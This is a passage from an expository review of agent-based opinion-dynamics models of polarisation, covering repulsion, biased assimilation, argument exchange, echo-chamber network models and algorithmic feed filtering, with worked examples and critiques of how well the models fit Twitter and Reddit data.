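The bracket containing the 2 is positive when the two opinions are less than 0.5 apart and negative when they are further apart. If μ is 0.5 and both agents update when they meet, a pair at 0.3 and 0.7 moves to 0.34 and 0.66 and keeps converging. A pair at 0.2 and 0.8 moves to 0.14 and 0.86. Their next meeting would push both past the ends of the scale, so the model stops them at 0 and 1.

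The agents at 0 and 1 then make it very hard for others to stay in the middle. A moderate at 0.45 moves towards the agent at 0, who is 0.45 away, and moves away from the agent at 1, who is 0.55 away, so both meetings take her towards 0. In a population spread evenly over the scale, the first extremists push people to the opposite side, those people pull their more moderate friends after them, and eventually everybody is at one end or the other. This is the pattern Abelson was looking for, and it has the largest possible variance.

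Repulsion can split a population only if there is plenty of disagreement to begin with. If no two people start more than 0.5 apart, nobody is pushed away and the rule is plain averaging. Some variants of the rule have a middle range of distances at which opinions don't change. Others let disagreement on an issue that matters greatly to someone push her away on a less important one.

The psychological case that people shift away from sources they dislike, or whose opinions are far from their own, rests on Fritz Heider's balance theory and Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. If it is uncomfortable to disagree with people one likes, it may be just as uncomfortable to agree with people one dislikes. However, *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports two experiments that found no such shift.

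Intuition is a poor guide to models that combine a pull and a push. In *Job Done?* (Liu, Mäs and colleagues, 2023), agents with a positive relationship pull each other closer if their opinions are similar enough, and agents with a negative relationship push each other apart if they disagree too much. Strengthening the pull or weakening the push sometimes increased division, and adding negative relationships, within or between groups, could reduce it. The first result makes sense given how moderates move in the basic model. An agent being driven to one end takes friends along, and takes more of them when the pull is stronger. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose simple settings, so their results are more useful for showing that intuition can mislead than for predicting how any real network will behave.

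Whether a population splits also depends on who sees whom. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) analyses a model in which people respond to the choices of their own party and react against those of the other. Two parties of similar size can reach consensus if everybody sees a fair sample of the population, but may split if people see the other side's choices disproportionately often. In a model with repulsion, more contact between the parties therefore does not necessarily reduce polarisation.

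### Splits without repulsion

If people seldom recoil from one another's views, Abelson's question is open again. One answer draws on a study by the psychologist Charles Lord and his colleagues. As *Knowledge through social networks* recounts, participants read two articles about capital punishment, one apparently showing that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Supporters and opponents tended to accept the article that supported their view and criticise the other, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Afterwards, the two groups were further apart.

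Pranav Dandekar, Ashish Goel and David Lee built it into an averaging model in 2013. Let x be an agent's opinion, read as her degree of support for a proposal, and let her give her own opinion a weight of 1. If d is the total weight of her contacts and s is the weighted sum of their opinions, then s measures the support she hears and d − s the opposition. Her next opinion is

new x = (x + xᵇ s) / (1 + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (d − s))

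The exponent b is her bias. At b = 0 the extra factors equal 1 and she averages. With a larger b, she discounts opinions that go against her own leaning. Suppose her opinion is 0.6 and she hears two contacts with opinions 0 and 1, each of weight 1, the equivalent of Lord's two articles. At b = 0 she moderates to 0.53, at b = 1 she stays at 0.6, and at b = 2 this balanced evidence moves her to 0.63.

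Agreement also strengthens an agent's opinion. At b = 1, an agent at 0.6 whose only contact is also at 0.6 moves to 0.63, a position neither of them held. No averaging model can produce this shift, and it does not require repulsion.

Whether the population splits depends on how much weight people give their own group relative to the other. With b still at 1, two groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 stay there if everyone weights both groups equally. If people give their own group twice the weight of the other, the groups move to 0.62 and 0.38 and continue to 1 and 0. Any extra weight on one's own group is enough to cause this split, while extra weight on the other group makes the two converge.

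Exchanging arguments is a second way a population can split. Persuasive argument theory, from the study of discussion groups, holds that people base opinions on the arguments they have in mind, and that a group which leans one way mostly hears arguments for that side. Mäs and Flache (2013) modelled this in *Differentiation without Distancing*. Each agent remembers a fixed number of arguments, and its opinion is their average, counting +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each against. An agent with four for and two against is at 0.33. In each interaction, an agent adds one of its partner's arguments to its memory and drops the one that has gone longest without mention. Two agents at 0.33 may hold different arguments, so if one passes on an argument in favour and the other drops one against, the listener moves to 0.67.

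Agents also prefer partners with similar opinions, and a parameter h sets how strongly. In one run, 100 agents each began with five arguments for and five against, so all had an opinion of exactly 0. But the arguments differed between agents, and h was high. After about 10,000 interactions, opinions covered the whole scale, and after about 30,000 the population had divided almost entirely into two halves, at −1 and +1. Under either averaging or repulsion, every opinion would have stayed at 0.

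The preference for similar partners has to be strong. Mäs and Flache ran groups of 20 agents 500 times at each of nine values of h, the strength of that preference. Below 3, every run ended in consensus, because people kept meeting others who supplied the missing arguments. At 3, one run in 500 ended in a complete split, and the proportion rose as h increased. They also tested the theory on 96 people in laboratory group discussions, and found that exchanging arguments can drive groups apart even when nobody distances themselves from anyone else. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work among real people for a short time, but it is far from showing that an electorate became divided this way. The split in the model also requires people to forget arguments they stop hearing.

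Sven Banisch and Eckehard Olbrich removed the arguments as well in 2019. Their agents choose between two opinions and learn from other people's reactions. An agent keeps a value for each opinion, a running estimate of how well it goes down, and voices the one with the higher value. A randomly chosen contact answers with approval (+1) if she prefers the same opinion and disapproval (−1) if not, and the agent updates the value of the opinion she voiced:

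new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × response

If the learning rate α is 0.1 and an agent values "yes" at 0.1 and "no" at 0, saying "yes" and getting approval raises its value to 0.19, and a second approval raises it to 0.27. If the first response is disapproval instead, the value of "yes" drops to −0.01, below that of "no", so she will say "no" next time. When a network's communities are sufficiently close-knit, each can become convinced of a different opinion even though ties still connect them, because people on the border get more approval from their own side than disapproval from the other. Likes and hostile replies are an obvious parallel to this feedback, and one attraction of the model for studying social media is that its agents don't need to consider one another's reasons.

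*The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* (Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami, 2024) suggests that even network communities may not be necessary. In its simulations, agents learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from outcomes that contradict them. This bias alone could polarise a group, without any assumption about who is connected to whom.

### Clusters, drift and opposed camps

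| Mechanism | Typical outcome when agreement fails | Can opinions pass their starting range? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | Several clusters, often moderate | No | A strict threshold |
| Bounded confidence with confident extremists | Drift to one end, or a split between both | No | Extremists from the start, and unsure moderates |
| Axelrod's model | Distinct regions | Traits have no scale | Few random changes |
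| Repulsive influence | Two camps at the ends | Yes | Wide disagreement from the start |
| Biased assimilation | Two camps at the ends | Yes | Strong bias and mostly like-minded contacts |
| Argument exchange | Two camps at the ends | Yes | A strong preference for similar partners |
| Learning from approval | Two convinced camps | Yes, in strength of conviction | Close-knit communities |

Five of the seven can end with two camps holding strong and opposite views, so that outcome is weak evidence of how the camps arose. The starting point is more informative. For example, a population might start with all opinions between 0.4 and 0.6, split into two communities that lean slightly different ways and have a few ties between them. Under bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.25, all connected people can influence each other, so they converge. There are no confident extremists to pull opinions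 apart, and repulsion never starts because no two people are more than 0.2 apart. Biased assimilation, argument exchange and learning from approval could each move the two communities to opposite ends of the scale, provided that people mostly interact with their own side.

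## Does choosing like-minded contacts create echo chambers?

Several of the rules that can split a moderate population work only if people interact mostly with their own side. A modeller can impose this separation by setting up a network of two communities before the simulation starts. In an adaptive network, the agents separate themselves, because their opinions affect which ties they keep and their ties affect their opinions.

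### Copy or rewire

In 2006 Holme and Newman proposed, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, what they thought might be the simplest model in which people both choose like-minded contacts and copy their contacts' opinions. Each person holds one of many possible opinions, which, like religions, have no order or distance between them. At each step the simulation picks a person at random. With probability φ she moves one of her ties to a random person who shares her opinion. Otherwise she copies the opinion of a random contact.

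Both moves tend to remove ties between people who disagree, so the network ends up in separate pieces, each with a single opinion. The size of the pieces depends on φ. If φ is 0, ties never move and everyone in each connected piece of the original network comes to agree. In a random network where people have four ties on average, about 98 per cent of them belong to one piece, so nearly everybody ends up with the same opinion. If φ is 1, nobody changes their mind, and the final groups are the people who held each opinion at the start.

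A critical value of φ separates the two outcomes. It was about 0.458 in simulations with four ties per person and ten initial holders per opinion, and it changes with either number. Above it, only small groups form. As φ falls below it, one community comes to include a share of the population that grows smoothly from zero and does not vanish in larger populations. Near the critical value, a slight shift in the balance between persuasion and choosing contacts can change the structure of the whole population.

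A version of the model with only two opinions can produce two opposed camps instead of many small groups. Starnini and colleagues describe one in which a person who disagrees with a contact either copies the contact's opinion or replaces the contact with somebody who agrees. The network splits into two opposed groups once the share of disagreements that lead to rewiring exceeds (k − 2)/(k − 1), where k is the average number of ties per person. This threshold is two thirds for four ties and eight ninths for ten, so a denser network can withstand more rewiring before it splits. Both opinions exist from the start, and rewiring preserves a disagreement that copying would otherwise have eliminated, without making anybody's view more extreme.

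### Unfollowing

Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, built a model closer to Twitter. Users hold opinions from −1 to 1, and each sees the ten latest messages from the accounts she follows. A message carries the opinion of whoever first wrote it. On her turn, a user moves her opinion part of the way towards the average of the messages within her confidence threshold and ignores the rest. She then reposts a message she agrees with or writes one of her own. Finally, with probability q, she picks a message outside her threshold, unfollows the account that delivered it and follows somebody else.

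Suppose a user with an opinion of 0.1 has a threshold of 0.4 and, at each turn, moves a fifth of the way towards the average of the messages within that threshold. She sees messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.55. The first two average 0.35, so she moves to 0.15. The third is outside her threshold and doesn't affect her opinion, but she may lose the contact who shared it, even if that person only reposted it and has an opinion of −0.2, which is within her threshold.

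With a threshold of 0.4, the simulations usually ended in two groups. Separate groups formed about ten times faster when influence and unfollowing were both fairly strong than when either was weak. With influence alone, the network stayed the same and opinions could take a long time to form clusters. With unfollowing alone, opinions did not change and the network could take a very long time to split.

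Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the new account to follow: a random user, a user whose message had been reposted, or a recommended user with similar views. Recommendations more than doubled the speed at which groups formed, but all three methods led to much the same groups, because the groups in this model depend on which accounts people drop.

They call the outcome polarisation, by which they mean distinct groups anywhere on the scale. The groups can therefore become fully segregated while the variance falls, as in the bounded confidence examples.

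The model was tested against retweets about American politics from the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. The rate of reposting came from earlier research, and the threshold and strength of influence were chosen to give the best fit. If the model runs long enough, it always removes every tie between users who disagree. The real network still had such ties, so each run was stopped when its segregation matched Twitter's. That match is therefore not evidence for the model, but two other features also matched. The simulated network had a similar share of closed triangles, in which two linked users share a third contact. The differences between pairs of users also had two peaks, one for pairs on the same side and one for pairs on opposite sides. The fitted version could not produce Twitter's few accounts with enormous followings.

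### When similar contacts bring agreement

The same kind of influence can have the opposite result if ties do not change. In *The role of homophily in the emergence of opinion controversies*, Gargiulo and Gandica (2018) grew a network one person at a time. Newcomers preferred to connect to people who already had many ties and people with similar opinions, and a parameter set how much similarity counted. The network then stayed fixed while connected pairs whose opinions were close enough averaged them.

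Without homophily, the population reached consensus only if people tolerated differences of about half the length of the opinion scale. Stronger homophily lowered the tolerance needed for consensus.

Like-minded contacts can help draw people with extreme opinions towards the centre. If someone at the far end of the scale has contacts drawn at random from the population, most of them are moderates, who soon converge near the centre. Their opinions are then too far from hers to influence her, and she keeps her opinion for good. If she has contacts who are only slightly more moderate than she is, she can move towards them. They have contacts who are slightly more moderate again, and so on to the centre. Opinions converge quickly inside each community and then slowly between communities, along the ties that join them.

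Sasahara's users cut those joining ties. Starnini and colleagues report that when people in a pairwise bounded confidence model can replace contacts whose opinions are far from their own, they must tolerate larger differences to reach consensus than they would on a fixed network. Rewiring also makes it easier for scattered minorities to find each other, so the population tends to form two camps instead of many fragments.

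Gargiulo and Gandica keep their network fixed because, they argue, friendships form slowly around a person's general outlook, while opinions on a particular law or referendum form too quickly for friendships to adjust. This is a fair description of neighbours and old schoolmates, but it suits online platforms less well, because users can unfollow an account in a second.

Their result also changes when they add a dominant news source fixed at one end of the scale. The source draws almost everybody to it if people meet it only occasionally, but leaves some behind if they meet it very often, for the same reason that a charismatic leader's stronger signal can win fewer converts. Without homophily, those left behind had no ties to one another, and resistance began when two fifths of interactions were with the source. With homophily, they connected with each other and formed a single large opposing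 camp, and resistance began at one fifth.

### Company that strengthens conviction

In all of these models, two people who agree have no effect on each other. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, instead let agreement strengthen an opinion. An opinion in their model can be any number. Its sign shows which side a person is on and its size shows her conviction. It changes continuously:

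rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α xⱼ)

The first term pulls person i's opinion back towards neutral, so someone who hears from nobody gradually loses their conviction. The second adds up the influence of everyone person i is hearing from at that moment. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if person j reaches person i at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The S-shaped function tanh roughly equals its input near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1, so no single contact can push harder than K, however extreme their opinion.

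The number α stands for how controversial the topic is. It determines how much influence a mild opinion has:

| Contact's opinion | Push when α = 0.05 | Push when α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

A contact with a mild preference has almost no influence when the topic is uncontroversial, but has nearly as much influence as someone with an extreme view when the topic is very controversial.

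Each interaction moves the listener's opinion towards the contact's side, whatever the listener already thinks. Two people at 0.4 can therefore drive each other to more extreme opinions, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.4. People on opposite sides pull each other back towards neutral rather than pushing each other apart.

Contacts in this model last only an instant. Each person has an activity between 0.01 and 1, the chance that she becomes active at a given moment. Most people have a low activity and a few have a very high one, as studies of online behaviour have found. An active person reaches m others, and each of them replies with probability r and so influences her in return. She picks whom to reach according to how close their opinions are:

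chance of choosing j is proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β)

The exponent β is the strength of homophily. If two people's opinions are 0.5 and 2 away from an agent's, the agent is equally likely to contact either at β = 0, 4 times as likely to contact the nearer one at β = 1, and 64 times as likely at β = 3.

Whether a population stays neutral depends on whether the pushes can overcome the pull back to zero. Leave out homophily and replace the changing contacts by their average. If ⟨a⟩ is the average activity, each person then hears from m(1 + r)⟨a⟩ others at any moment. Suppose everybody has drifted to the same small opinion x. For small values tanh(αx) is about αx, which gives

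rate of change of x ≈ (K m (1 + r) ⟨a⟩ α − 1) x

If the bracket is negative, x shrinks back to zero. If it is positive, x grows. The dividing line is a controversialness of

α_c = 1 / ((1 + r) K m ⟨a⟩)

In the main simulations, m is 10, r is 0.5 and ⟨a⟩ is about 0.041. With K = 3, the critical value is about 0.54.

Baumann and colleagues started 1,000 agents evenly spread between −1 and 1 and found three outcomes, all with K = 3:

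| Controversialness α | Homophily β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Everybody becomes neutral |
| 3 | 0 | Everybody moves to one side, which side being a matter of chance |
| 3 | 3 | Two opposed camps |

In the last two cases, many agents ended up with opinions far outside their starting range. In the first row, agents strongly preferred similar contacts but still lost all their differences, because the topic was not controversial enough for agreement to reinforce itself, so strong homophily alone did not divide them. When the topic's controversialness is above the critical value, homophily determines whether agents form one camp or two.

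At moderate homophily, the two camps eventually end up on one side, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β and soon becomes too long to simulate. Two camps also formed when the initial opinions ran from −0.1 to 1.9, so that almost everybody started on the same side.

In the model, more active people also hold more extreme opinions. If everybody holds an extreme opinion on the same side, person i's opinion is about K m (⟨a⟩ + r aᵢ), where aᵢ is her activity. With the settings above, that is 1.4 for the least active person and 16.2 for the most active. More active people reach more others and so get more replies, and each reply from their own side strengthens their opinion.

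Baumann and colleagues compared the model with tweets about abortion, Obamacare and gun control by 1,838 to 4,828 users per topic. They scored each user by the political leaning of the news sites they linked to. On all three topics, the scores formed two peaks, more active users were more extreme, and users' scores resembled the average score of the accounts they followed. The model reproduced the general shape of all three patterns. However, the researchers took only r from the Twitter data. They chose K, α and β to fit, using different values for different comparisons, and did not separately measure how controversial each topic was. A week of tweets also doesn't show how users came to hold their opinions. Sasahara and colleagues obtained a similar two-peaked pattern from a different model, in which nobody's opinion can leave its initial range.

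### What people pass on

People online often share posts that others wrote. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2025) models this by giving each user a short memory of the posts she has received. When she is active, she shares either a new post, with an opinion drawn at random from −1 to 1, or the latest post in her memory. Followers who receive it move a fixed step towards or away from its opinion. The chance of moving away is half the distance between the post's opinion and their own, so it is one in four at a distance of 0.5 and certain at the maximum distance of 2. Followers may then unfollow her if their opinions differ from hers.

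In one comparison, 1,000 simulated users who always offered new posts ended up in a single network with opinions around neutral. Under the same settings, users who offered a new post only one time in ten, and otherwise reposted, split into two dense groups with largely opposing opinions. Reposting keeps a few old posts in circulation, so users see less variety. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), which adds reposting to the Hegselmann-Krause model, also found that reposting strongly affects whether echo chambers form.

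In a second experiment, Oliveira and colleagues tested what could undo a split. They gave 500 users an opinion of 1 and 500 an opinion of −1, allowed only 1% of ties to run between the two groups, and prohibited unfollowing. They compared two posting habits. Under the first, users post content close to their own opinion and also content directly opposed to it, as someone might to mock the opposing view. Under the second, they never post anything more than 1 away from their own opinion.

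When the platform's filter, which limits who receives whose posts, was at an intermediate setting, the first habit kept the population polarised. The second generally ended the polarisation once about 30 per cent of posts were new. The results differ because a follower at 1 always recoils from a post at −1, so posts mocking the other side keep her at the extreme, but she moves towards a post at 0.5 from her own side three times out of four. When the filter blocked most posts, the population stayed polarised under either habit.

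Oliveira and colleagues also fitted the model to the sizes of retweet chains in two Twitter debates, over Brexit in 2016 and over vaccines in Italy in 2018. It reproduced most of the chain sizes, though not the largest, and the same settings produced two-humped opinion distributions. This is better evidence than a match of opinions alone, because they had not fitted the model to opinions. But it doesn't show that reposting divides people. In the best fits, the Brexit simulation was more sharply divided, even though 66 per cent of its posts were new rather than reposted, compared with 9 per cent in the vaccine simulation. The two fits also differed in the platform's filter and in how far one post moves a reader's opinion.

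### Contact beyond the neighbourhood

Each model so far has been about one opinion. *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) examines how multiple separate divisions come to coincide. Its simulation compares a society where people influence those who live near them with one where digital media put them in touch with people far away.

Suppose a country has two towns of equal size, each half Republican and half Democrat, and a question with two answers, scored 1 and −1. If people listen only to their neighbours, one town may settle on 1 and the other on −1, which splits both parties evenly. If people can instead find and listen to fellow partisans in the other town, all Republicans may settle on 1 and all Democrats on −1. In both cases the variance of opinion is 1 and people have become more like those they listen to, but in the second case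 you can tell a person's party from their answer. If the same happens with religion, food and music, neighbours from different parties have little left in common.

In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg gives the example that Republicans in Mississippi can be closer to the Democrats of their state than to Republicans in Texas. He argues that such cross-cutting divisions keep conflict low, and that nonlocal contact aligns them, which is how sorting leads to affective polarisation. He compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where opposing groups form and fight, and rejects the idea that people grow extreme by hearing their own arguments repeated.

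In Törnberg's account, polarisation comes from having a wider choice of contacts, and people need not be cut off from the other side. Homophily still plays a part, since partisans must be readier to learn from their own side. But the process would not show up in the variance on any single question, or in an E-I index that rose towards zero as people met more opponents.

### Cause or companion?

Starnini and colleagues conclude from the modelling literature that echo chambers "tend to co-occur with polarization rather than directly cause it". In a model like Baumann's, they argue, a few simpler mechanisms produce strong opinions, opposed camps and echo chambers all at once. (Baumann and Starnini are authors of both the model and the review.)

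Other models support treating polarisation and echo chambers as separate, because they produce one without the other. Starnini and colleagues cite a version of the argument-exchange model in which agents mostly accept arguments that suit their existing opinion. It splits the population even when agents have no preference for similar partners. *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (2021), which presents the model that Oliveira and colleagues extended, reports many polarised outcomes in which no echo chamber formed. Conversely, Gargiulo and Gandica's networks begin as communities of like-minded people and end in consensus.

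The conclusion holds for echo chambers as an outcome, but it does not extend to homophily, the preference for similar contacts that helps to build them. When the modeller switches off homophily in Baumann's model, the two camps become one, so homophily is a cause of the split there, though only when the topic is controversial.

The models differ partly in how fast ties change compared with opinions. Gargiulo and Gandica's ties never change, so a path to the centre stays open. Sasahara's users cut that path within a few turns, and Baumann's agents renew their contacts a hundred times in each unit of time used for opinion change. Holme and Newman's φ sets the relative speed directly, and raising it past its critical value turns one large community into many small ones.

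The other main difference is what like-minded people do to each other. Take two equal groups with opinions x and −x, and let h be the share of each person's contact that is with her own group. Under plain averaging her next opinion is

hx − (1 − h)x = (2h − 1)x

so the groups draw together, however slowly, as long as they have any contact. Under Baumann's rule, with the average activity for everybody, the same factor appears in a different place:

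rate of change of x = −x + C (2h − 1) tanh(αx)

where C is K m (1 + r)⟨a⟩, or 1.84 for the settings above. With α = 3 and 90 per cent of contact within groups, groups that start at 0.4 and −0.4 move out to about 1.47 and −1.47.

*Transitions between polarisation and radicalisation in a temporal bi-layer echo chambers model* (Gajewski, Sienkiewicz and Hołyst, 2021) studies two groups of this kind, which are opposed from the start and whose members have no preference for similar opinions. The groups stayed split while the influence between them was weak, but when it passed a critical strength, both suddenly moved to the same side. In the example here, this happens when the share of contact within groups falls below about 65 per cent.

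## Does algorithmic filtering increase polarisation in the models?

On real platforms, users and ranking software together determine whose posts a person sees. Chitra and Musco tested Pariser's idea of the filter bubble by adding a platform to Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people average their contacts' opinions with their own innate opinion.

### A platform that minimises disagreement

Chitra and Musco call the platform the network administrator. It cannot change anybody's opinion directly, but it can change the weights of ties, as a feed does when it shows Ana more of Ben's posts and fewer of Cleo's. They assume that people engage more with content they agree with, so the administrator tries to minimise total disagreement, counting each tie once:

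D = Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the opinions two people express and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie between them. In each round of the simulation, users settle at their equilibrium opinions under the current weights. The administrator then chooses the weights that minimise D with those opinions held fixed. The rounds repeat until nothing changes.

An administrator minimising disagreement without constraints would cut every tie, since an empty network has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore keep each user's total tie weight constant, so that nobody spends less time on the platform. They also limit how much the network can change from the original. The square root of the sum of squared changes in tie weights must be less than ε times the square root of the sum of squared original weights.

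Two further quantities describe the users. Polarisation, P, is the variance multiplied by the number of people. Internal conflict, I, is the sum of squared distances between what people express and their innate opinions. At equilibrium these obey a conservation law:

P + 2D + I = constant

The constant is the spread of the innate opinions, which does not depend on the ties. For example, two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 and a tie of weight 1 settle at +1/3 and −1/3. P is then 2/9, D is 4/9 and I is 8/9, so P + 2D + I = 2/9 + 8/9 + 8/9 = 2. If the tie has weight 4, they settle at +1/9 and −1/9, and the sum is 2/81 + 32/81 + 128/81 = 2.

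The law shows why the administrator's changes tend to increase polarisation. Users' opinions settle where D + I is smallest for the current weights. The administrator then lowers D while opinions, and therefore I, stay fixed, so D + I never rises from one round to the next. Since P + D equals the constant minus (D + I), P + D never falls. If the administrator reduces disagreement, polarisation must rise by at least as much.

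### Two communities and a few bridges

How much polarisation rises depends on how many ties join the two communities. Chitra and Musco calculate this for communities of n people each, with innate opinions of +1 in one and −1 in the other. Two people in the same community have a tie with probability p, and two people in different communities have one with a lower probability q, so each person has on average nq ties to the other community.

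Suppose everybody has exactly the average number. The two sides then mirror each other, at z and −z. In this model a person's innate opinion equals her expressed opinion plus the total pull that separates her from her contacts. Contacts on her own side hold her opinion and add nothing, while each cross-tie adds 2z. Therefore

z + 2nq·z = 1, which gives z = 1 / (2nq + 1)

All 2n people are at this distance from the mean of 0, so

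P = 2n / (2nq + 1)²

With 100 people on each side, the greatest possible polarisation is 200:

| Cross-ties per person | Opinions | Polarisation P | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.09 | 1.7 | 16.5 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 139 | 28 |

Cutting each person's cross-ties from five to one multiplies polarisation by thirteen. The formula doesn't include the number of ties within each side, so the result is the same if an administrator who must keep everyone's total constant replaces the four lost ties with ties to people's own side. Chitra and Musco proved that random networks of this kind follow the formula up to constant factors, as long as people have at least one cross-tie on average and enough ties within their own side. They call the state in the top row "fragile consensus", because a few cross-ties keep people near neutral even though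 their innate opinions are as far apart as possible.

The last column implies that the administrator can end up with more disagreement than it started with, even when it makes the best cut available at the time. When it cuts cross-ties from five to one per person, opinions are still at ±0.09, so disagreement first drops from 16.5 to 3.3. But the two sides now influence each other less, so their opinions move out to ±0.33 and disagreement across the remaining ties rises to 44. To finish below 16.5, the administrator would have to leave fewer than 0.05 cross-ties per person.

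The fragility also depends on how much weight people give their innate opinions. In this version of the model, a person with 20 contacts gives her innate opinion only 1/21 of the total weight. If everyone instead gives their innate opinion half the weight and divides the other half equally among their contacts, replacing four of each person's five cross-ties with ties to their own side moves opinions from ±0.67 to ±0.91. Polarisation then rises from 89 to 165, less than double, compared with a thirteen-fold rise under the original weighting.

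### The Twitter and Reddit figures

Chitra and Musco tested their simulated network administrator on two real networks. One had 548 Twitter users who took part in the debate over the 2013 Delhi assembly election, with 3,638 ties. The other had 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum, with 8,969 ties. At a change limit of 0.5, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and about 700-fold on the Reddit network. They concluded that recommender systems can greatly increase polarisation.

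These increases are less dramatic than they look. Polarisation on this measure can't exceed the number of users, so the Reddit network must have started at no more than 0.8 out of 556 to rise 700-fold. The Twitter network must have started at no more than about 9 out of 548. On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, that puts the typical user within 0.04 of the mean on Reddit and within 0.13 on Twitter. Since nearly all users agreed at the start, polarisation may still have been low after these increases.

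The simulation's starting point is also partly an artefact of how the innate opinions were estimated. Chitra and Musco used software to score the sentiment of each user's posts and treated the average score as the user's expressed opinion. They then ran the equilibrium equation backwards to find the innate opinions. For a Reddit user at 0.5 whose 32 contacts, about the average number, are all at 0.3, this gives an innate opinion of 0.5 + 32 × 0.2 = 6.9, on a scale that stops at 1. Chitra and Musco cut such values back to the end of the scale, so the simulation no longer starts from the opinions that users expressed. They describe the result as a rough estimate.

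A change of 0.5 is also substantial. In a network whose ties all have weight 1, if the administrator spreads the freed weight thinly over new pairs, it can delete nearly a quarter of all ties or halve almost every tie. The effect was far smaller on an artificial network, where changes of this size started from visible disagreement. Shifting 30 per cent of the weight there raised polarisation by 260 per cent.

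The Reddit administrator also failed to reduce disagreement, which rose for every limit below 0.7, as in the upper rows of the two-community table. A company that tracked engagement would presumably notice and stop, but the administrator adjusts ties using only current opinions. Chitra and Musco found that a small change to its objective nearly removes the rise in polarisation. A tie in the Reddit data means only that two people had both posted in at least two other forums, which doesn't show that either had read the other.

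Reducing contact between the sides still increases polarisation, because each side drifts back towards the position it would hold in isolation. A moderate whose feed fills up with more extreme contacts can end up with a more extreme opinion than her innate one, but nobody's opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme innate opinion in the population.

### Ranking a feed

Many modellers keep the ties between users fixed and filter the posts they see. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates 100,000 users who each hold opinion A or opinion B. When a user becomes active, she posts her opinion to all her friends and then reads the top 20 posts in her own feed. She adopts A with a probability equal to the share of those posts that favour A. The feed shows posts in random order, oldest first, newest first, or with those that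 match her current opinion on top.

When half of the users began with opinion A, the shares stayed at about half and half under all four ways of ordering the feed. When a fifth began with A, the shares held steady under the three orderings that ignore opinion, but showing users the posts they agreed with first cut the minority to between 6 and 9 per cent, depending on the network. A user who holds B and has 20 posts for B waiting sees only those and so cannot switch, whereas a user who holds A among mostly B friends soon runs out of posts for A, and posts for B fill the rest of her feed.

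With opinions scored as +1 and −1, the variance in that second population fell from 0.64 to between about 0.23 and 0.33. By the usual measure, showing people what they already believed made the population less polarised, because it shrank the minority.

Perra and Rocha report polarisation in the sense that users end up among friends who share their opinion. This happened mainly in clustered networks, where a person's friends tend to know one another, and it occurred even when the overall split of opinion stayed at half and half. With feeds of only five posts, random and newest-first orderings had a stronger effect on clustered networks than the personalised ordering did, since a feed that favours a user's own opinion can also protect a local minority. Much of the sorting in this model therefore comes from copying neighbours in a clustered network, with or without a filter.

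The largest shift in opinions came from promoting one view to everybody, not from personalisation. When the platform replaced a tenth of the posts with posts for A, the share of users holding A grew from a fifth to a majority within about 150 time steps, and almost everybody held A by step 500. Clusters of like-minded users slowed this down when the platform replaced only one post in twenty. In this model, such promotion produces agreement, which is a different concern from polarisation.

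Bounded confidence gives filtering more to do. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, took the pairwise version, in which two people meet and move together if their opinions differ by no more than a threshold. An algorithm now chooses whom each person meets:

chance that i meets j is proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−γ)

When γ = 0, meetings are random. Baumann and colleagues use the same formula for homophily, with the exponent representing people's own preferences about whom they interact with. The mathematics here is the same for filter bubbles and echo chambers, so a finding about one applies equally to the other.

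With 500 people and a threshold of 0.35, the model reached consensus without algorithmic bias, and extra clusters began to appear when the bias strength γ reached 1.3. At a threshold of 0.32, they appeared below γ = 1, and at γ = 1.6 nearly every run ended in two camps. Where the unbiased model already produced two camps, adding bias moved the number towards three. Small populations split more readily than large ones, as did populations that started with a gap in the middle of the opinion scale.

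When everybody was willing to listen to everybody, consensus always formed eventually, but bias made it take much longer. At a threshold of 0.4, the number of meetings needed before opinions settle grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so a bias of γ = 1.6 requires about 140 times as many meetings as no bias. Sîrbu and colleagues argue that a real population might never reach consensus in the time it has. The slowdown may be the more robust result, because it appeared at every threshold they tried.

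The clusters count as polarisation only in a limited sense, because two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75 have a variance of 0.0625, lower than the 0.083 of the evenly spread population they came from. The algorithm prevents some convergence but does not push anyone outwards. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds news media to the same model and starts it from a Twitter network of Italian users who were arguing over footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020. In that setting, algorithmic bias made the discussion less polarised. The random starting conditions usually used in the model lack the clustered ties and existing camps of a real controversy.

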